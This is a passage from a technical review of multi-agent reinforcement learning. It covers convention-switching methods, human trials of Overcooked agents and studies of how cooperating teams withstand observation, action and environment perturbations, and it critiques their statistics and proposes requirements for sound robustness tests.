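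Suppose an agent and its partner have settled on a convention worth 6 per round, with 20 rounds left. Trying to switch to one worth 10 takes three rounds, which earn no reward. The agent then earns 170 in total if the partner can follow, or 102 if it can't and they return to the old convention, compared with 120 for not trying. The attempt is worthwhile if the probability that the partner can follow is above about 26%.

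Sriraman and colleagues report that when conventions had different values, gains were 10–50% with adaptive partners and losses were 0–5% with fixed ones. The table gives normalised scores for the versions in which every convention had a different value.

| Game | Fixed partners, FCP | Fixed partners, ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners, FCP | Adaptive partners, ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
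| Matching actions | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Sharing factory tasks | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

In the matching game, another method outperformed FCP with adaptive partners, scoring 48.1, which reduces ConventionPlay's lead to 9%. ConventionPlay's shortfall with fixed partners can also exceed 5%. It scored about 9% less than the best method in a version of the factory game where only some conventions differed in value. Its training assumes a small number of clearly separate conventions, so it is unclear how well it would work in a game like Hanabi.

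### Trials with people

Four of these methods have recent trials with human partners.

| Method | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TALENTS | 119 | Higher team scores than GAMMA and a plain best response to a population |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 66 | Higher scores than GAMMA and another generative method, and most often ranked first |
| State blocking | 40 | Highest scores in all five kitchens, and the fewest collisions per delivery |
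| CooT | 36 | Highest score of four methods, and the favourite of 18 participants |

Kang and colleagues found that agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, which they attribute to differences in the participants' experience with Overcooked. In CooT's trial, the methods also ranked differently with people than with agents. The table shows average scores in Coordination Ring.

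| Method | Simulated partners | People |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Imitation | 26.2 | 51.0 |

HSP had the highest average with simulated partners, though not by a meaningful margin, and the lowest with people. Imitation did much worse than HSP in simulation but better in the trial with people. Results with simulated partners would therefore have been a poor guide to which agent people work with best, perhaps because people are more accommodating than a simulated cook that never touches dishes.

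The trials' results also come from fewer people than took part. TALENTS removed inactive participants and unreliable survey answers, and its reported statistics imply that about 86 people remained in the comparison of scores and 64 in the ratings of teamwork. It also slowed its agents to human speed, because people take only three or four actions a second in a game that allows ten.

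## How well robustness carries over to perturbations not trained for

In StarCraft, teams trained with WALL won 92% of battles against the attack they had trained on and 14% against a newer one. Nobody can train a team on every fault it will meet, so it matters whether such a drop is typical. Li and colleagues studied this question for cooperating agents, using about 230,000 GPU-hours.

### 18 tasks and 13 perturbations

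Li and colleagues used simulators built on real systems or real data:

- Two robot hands push, stack, turn or catch objects (six tasks).
- Quadrotor drones hold formations or fly through each other's groups (six tasks).
- Traffic signals control a grid of junctions, or cars follow a leader (three tasks).
- Between 6 and 38 solar inverters keep a power grid's voltage within limits (three tasks).

The teams were trained with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a variant of MAPPO for agents with different roles. All three are policy-gradient methods, so the results may not hold for QMIX, the value-based method on which many robust methods for StarCraft are built.

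The researchers started from one set of default settings and changed one at a time, which gave 34 versions. By their count, training each version on 18 tasks with five random seeds produced 3,060 policies. They tested each policy 27 times: once undisturbed, 13 times for robustness (performance during a perturbation) and 13 times for resilience (performance after it). This gives the 82,620 experiments in the study's title. They took the distinction between robustness and resilience from fields such as control theory and ecology.

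Twelve of the perturbations come from six kinds of disturbance:

| | Random | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Gaussian noise | The error that most changes the agent's action probabilities at that step | Errors from an attacker trained to do lasting damage |
| Actions | Random actions | The action with the lowest estimated value, or the least likely one | Actions from an attacker trained to lower the team's reward |

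Each disturbance has a weak version applied to all agents and a stronger version applied to a single agent. According to the appendix, the exception is the learned action attack on one agent, which always replaces that agent's actions. Comparisons between attacks on one agent and attacks on all agents therefore involve different strengths as well as different numbers of agents.

The thirteenth perturbation randomizes the environment's parameters. Some, such as mass or the number of obstacles, change the task itself. Others are reward weights, which can change a trained policy's score without changing its behavior. One is a training setting for reusing stored experience.

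### Good teams and mild perturbations

A team that does well undisturbed usually also does well under a mild perturbation. Li and colleagues measured this with the Pearson correlation, $r$, which is 1 when two scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation between undisturbed and disturbed scores weakened as the perturbation did more damage. This trend was close to linear, with a strength of $r$ = 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience (p < 0.001 for both).

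For changes to the environment, undisturbed scores had correlations above 0.88 with robustness and above 0.95 with resilience. The reward weights may account for some of this, because rescaling a score preserves much of the original ranking. For action perturbations, the trend with severity was weak ($r$ = 0.37, p = 0.19), mainly because MADDPG performed unusually well when one agent misbehaved. Without MADDPG, $r$ rose to 0.69.

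The correlation would weaken somewhat whatever the policies were like, because if an attack brings every team's score close to zero, hardly any differences remain for cooperative skill to explain. Ordinary tuning still seems to help with small disturbances, but a good undisturbed score seems to be a poor guide to performance under large ones.

### Whether one kind of robustness predicts another

Li and colleagues compared scores under every pair of perturbations. Scores correlated less across kinds of perturbation (observation, action and environment) than within a kind. An analysis of variance, which compares differences between groups with variation inside them, gave $F(2,153)$ = 9.53 for robustness and 14.51 for resilience (p < 0.001). Attacks on one agent and attacks on all agents also seemed to form separate groups, with $F(1,142)$ = 4.36 for robustness and 7.00 for resilience (p < 0.05).

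They call these kinds of robustness uncorrelated, which is too strong, because the tests show only that some correlations are smaller than others.

The analysis also seems to count each pair of perturbations twice, because thirteen perturbations form 78 pairs but the 153 degrees of freedom in brackets imply 156 correlations. Halving the sample reduces the first two values of $F$ to about 4.7 and 7.1, which are still significant. The other test implies 144 correlations, the number of cells in a full 12 × 12 table, including those that compare a perturbation with itself. Halving that sample reduces the values of $F$ to about 2.2 and 3.5, neither of which is significant at the 5% level. The evidence is therefore reasonable for different kinds of perturbation but weak for one agent against all.

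MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO did not differ significantly overall, but MADDPG coped better with action noise and the other two with observation noise. MADDPG adds noise to its agents' actions throughout training, so its teams have already trained with wrong actions. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage under observation noise to the centralised critic in MAPPO and HAPPO, but MADDPG also has one, so the critic alone cannot explain the difference.

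A larger gap in the evidence is that the policies in the main study were not trained against any perturbation. The study shows that ordinary policies that withstand one perturbation may not withstand another. A different experiment is needed to test whether training a policy against the first perturbation helps it withstand the second.

### Policies hardened against one perturbation

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, tested this with single agents. Their main comparison ran 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 variations of the environment and actions, testing each source of change separately. Methods did not reliably do best on the kind of change they were designed for. A method trained against corrupted observations led the online methods on both observation and action errors. Another, trained with varied physics, led on changed dynamics and delayed actions.

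This partly contradicts the view that robustness to one kind of perturbation doesn't carry over to others. But a method can also rank first because its base algorithm is strong. One group of methods, which learn from imagined future experience, scored 9.8 points above the average standard algorithm but only 2.5 points above their own base algorithm, and the uncertainty interval for the 2.5-point gain includes zero.

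The benefit of robust training also shrank as conditions got worse. Robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest of four levels and 5.1 points higher at the most severe. For a simulated walking robot, the mildest level changed gravity by 10% and the most severe by 40%. When Chen and colleagues combined several changes, even the strongest robust methods fell below half their undisturbed score on both tasks tested.

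Among cooperating agents, robustness to one attack can carry over to another without the reverse being true. Teams trained with WALL collapsed under the interaction-breaking attack, but teams that Lee and colleagues trained on that attack still won 86% of battles under WALL's attack. One possible reason is that the interaction-breaking attack corrupts both observations and actions, whereas WALL's changes only actions. Lee and colleagues prove that a team facing a fixed attacker of this kind is in effect acting in an ordinary environment with different dynamics and observations. Standard algorithms can therefore train teams against the attack, but the proof does not guarantee that training in one altered environment helps in another.

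### Settings that help or hurt

Li and colleagues found that changing hyperparameters, the settings a designer fixes before training, had a stronger effect than changing the algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. The table gives the main results and the proposed reasons for them.

| Setting | What it does | Effect | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keeps the best version saved during training, not the last | Helped | Robustness keeps changing after the ordinary score levels off |
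| Faster critic learning | Gives the critic larger update steps than the policy | Helped | The critic's estimates keep up with the changing policy |
| Leaky ReLU | Lets a network unit pass on a small signal when its input is negative, where plain ReLU gives 0 | Helped | Units that ReLU silenced in training can switch on unexpectedly in new conditions |
| Parameter sharing | Uses one network for all agents | Often hurt | Agents cannot specialise, and all have the same weaknesses |
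| Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) | Combines value estimates from many steps to judge an action | Often hurt | Irregular rewards make those estimates unreliable |
| PopArt | Rescales the critic's targets as returns grow or shrink | Often hurt | Rescaling is unnecessary when rewards keep a stable scale |

More exploration helped MAPPO and HAPPO too, but its effect on MADDPG varied by task.

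GAE estimates how much better an action turned out than the critic expected:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With the default values γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an error ten steps ahead still has 54% of its full weight. This causes little trouble if the critic predicts rewards well, but such errors may accumulate in the robot-hand tasks, where rewards are erratic.

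All these effects were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the tests probably overstate the certainty. Several use 162 comparisons, which matches 18 tasks × 3 algorithms × 3 measures, and the three measures come from the same policies, so they are not independent. The test of parameter sharing also uses 162 comparisons, although HAPPO does not support sharing.

Some of the advice also depends on the task. With MAPPO on a simulated running robot controlled by six agents, turning GAE off cut the reward from 19,273 to 6,629, while giving each agent its own network raised it to 28,280. In a StarCraft battle with three marines, separate networks lowered the reward from 18.6 to 11.6. When Li and colleagues analysed combinations of settings, parameter sharing contributed positively, which they attribute to the traffic tasks, where the agents are alike. Leaky ReLU and turning GAE off contributed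 negatively, so the evidence for recommending those two is weaker than it appears in the table.

### How much of the gain is selection

With the best settings for each task, cooperation improved by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. Each gain is a percentage of the default version's improvement over an untrained team. When Li and colleagues reused the settings with ERNIE, the method that penalises sudden changes in behaviour, cooperation improved by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%.

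These gains suggest that researchers can mistake the effect of tuning for robustness when they compare a carefully tuned robust method with a baseline at default settings. The gains don't show protection against new perturbations, because Li and colleagues chose the settings based on their combined cooperation, robustness and resilience scores, and the ERNIE test used the same kinds of perturbation.

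This problem is particularly direct in early stopping, because it saves the version with the highest sum of the three scores. Suppose ten saved versions are equally robust, but each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best-scoring version would appear about 7.7 points better than average. Early stopping raised robustness by 13.62% on average, compared with 2.85% for cooperation and 2.48% for resilience. Some of the robustness gain may be real, but measuring how much would require a new test on perturbations that weren't used to choose the version.

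### What other evaluation suites test

Robust-Gymnasium, the benchmark by Gu and colleagues, includes twelve tasks in which several agents each control some joints of one robot. Its multi-agent experiments cover only MAPPO and IPPO on a simulated running robot, with disturbances to some or all agents. In the main multi-agent test, the disturbances were present during both training and testing, so it measures how well agents learn despite known noise, which is easier than withstanding a disturbance they have never encountered. The benchmark also allows disturbances that begin only after training.

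*OmniPiano* (2026), a suite of piano-playing tasks for simulated hands, can change observations, actions, rewards, gravity, friction and the hands' starting positions, separately or together. Researchers can therefore test whether a policy that is robust to each of two perturbations alone is also robust to both at once.

A suite can contain many perturbations and still leave out an important kind. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides changes by five sources: the starting state, the observations, the way chosen actions are carried out, the dynamics and the reward. None of the studies it surveys tested changes in the observations or in how actions are carried out. The framework also separates changes before deployment from changes during it, and measures how long an agent takes to recover.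 Li and colleagues' resilience score records only the return after a disturbance, so a quick partial recovery and a slow complete one can get the same score.

Jing and colleagues separately test how agents handle new partners and new kitchens. They publish lists of which partners and layouts are for training and which are for testing, so other researchers can repeat the same split.

### Requirements for a sound test

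A test of whether robustness carries over needs at least these steps:

1. Before training, set aside whole kinds of perturbation for the final test. Different random draws of the same noise are not enough. Designers should not use the reserved kinds for tuning or early stopping either.
2. Once the policy is finished, train new adversaries against it from several starting points. The Go programs that beat old adversaries and lost to new ones show why a stored set of attacks is insufficient.
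3. Disturb each agent in turn, then the whole team, at several strengths and in combination.
4. Report the undisturbed score, along with the scores of the same base algorithm, tuned with equal care but without robust training.

An average can hide the fault a designer most needs to know about. If a team of five wins 90% of its battles when any one of four agents fails but 10% when the fifth fails, its average across the five cases is 74%.

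The undisturbed score is needed because the share of performance a team keeps can mislead on its own. A team that falls from 95 to 60 keeps 63% of its score, and one that falls from 70 to 60 keeps 86%. Both teams do equally well under the perturbation, but the first does much better without it.

Such a test is practical for a few finished policies. The study by Li and colleagues used an average of about 75 GPU-hours per trained policy, including the tests. Attacking stronger agents can take far more computation, as it did with KataGo, so researchers who report that no attack succeeded should state how much computation they used in the search.
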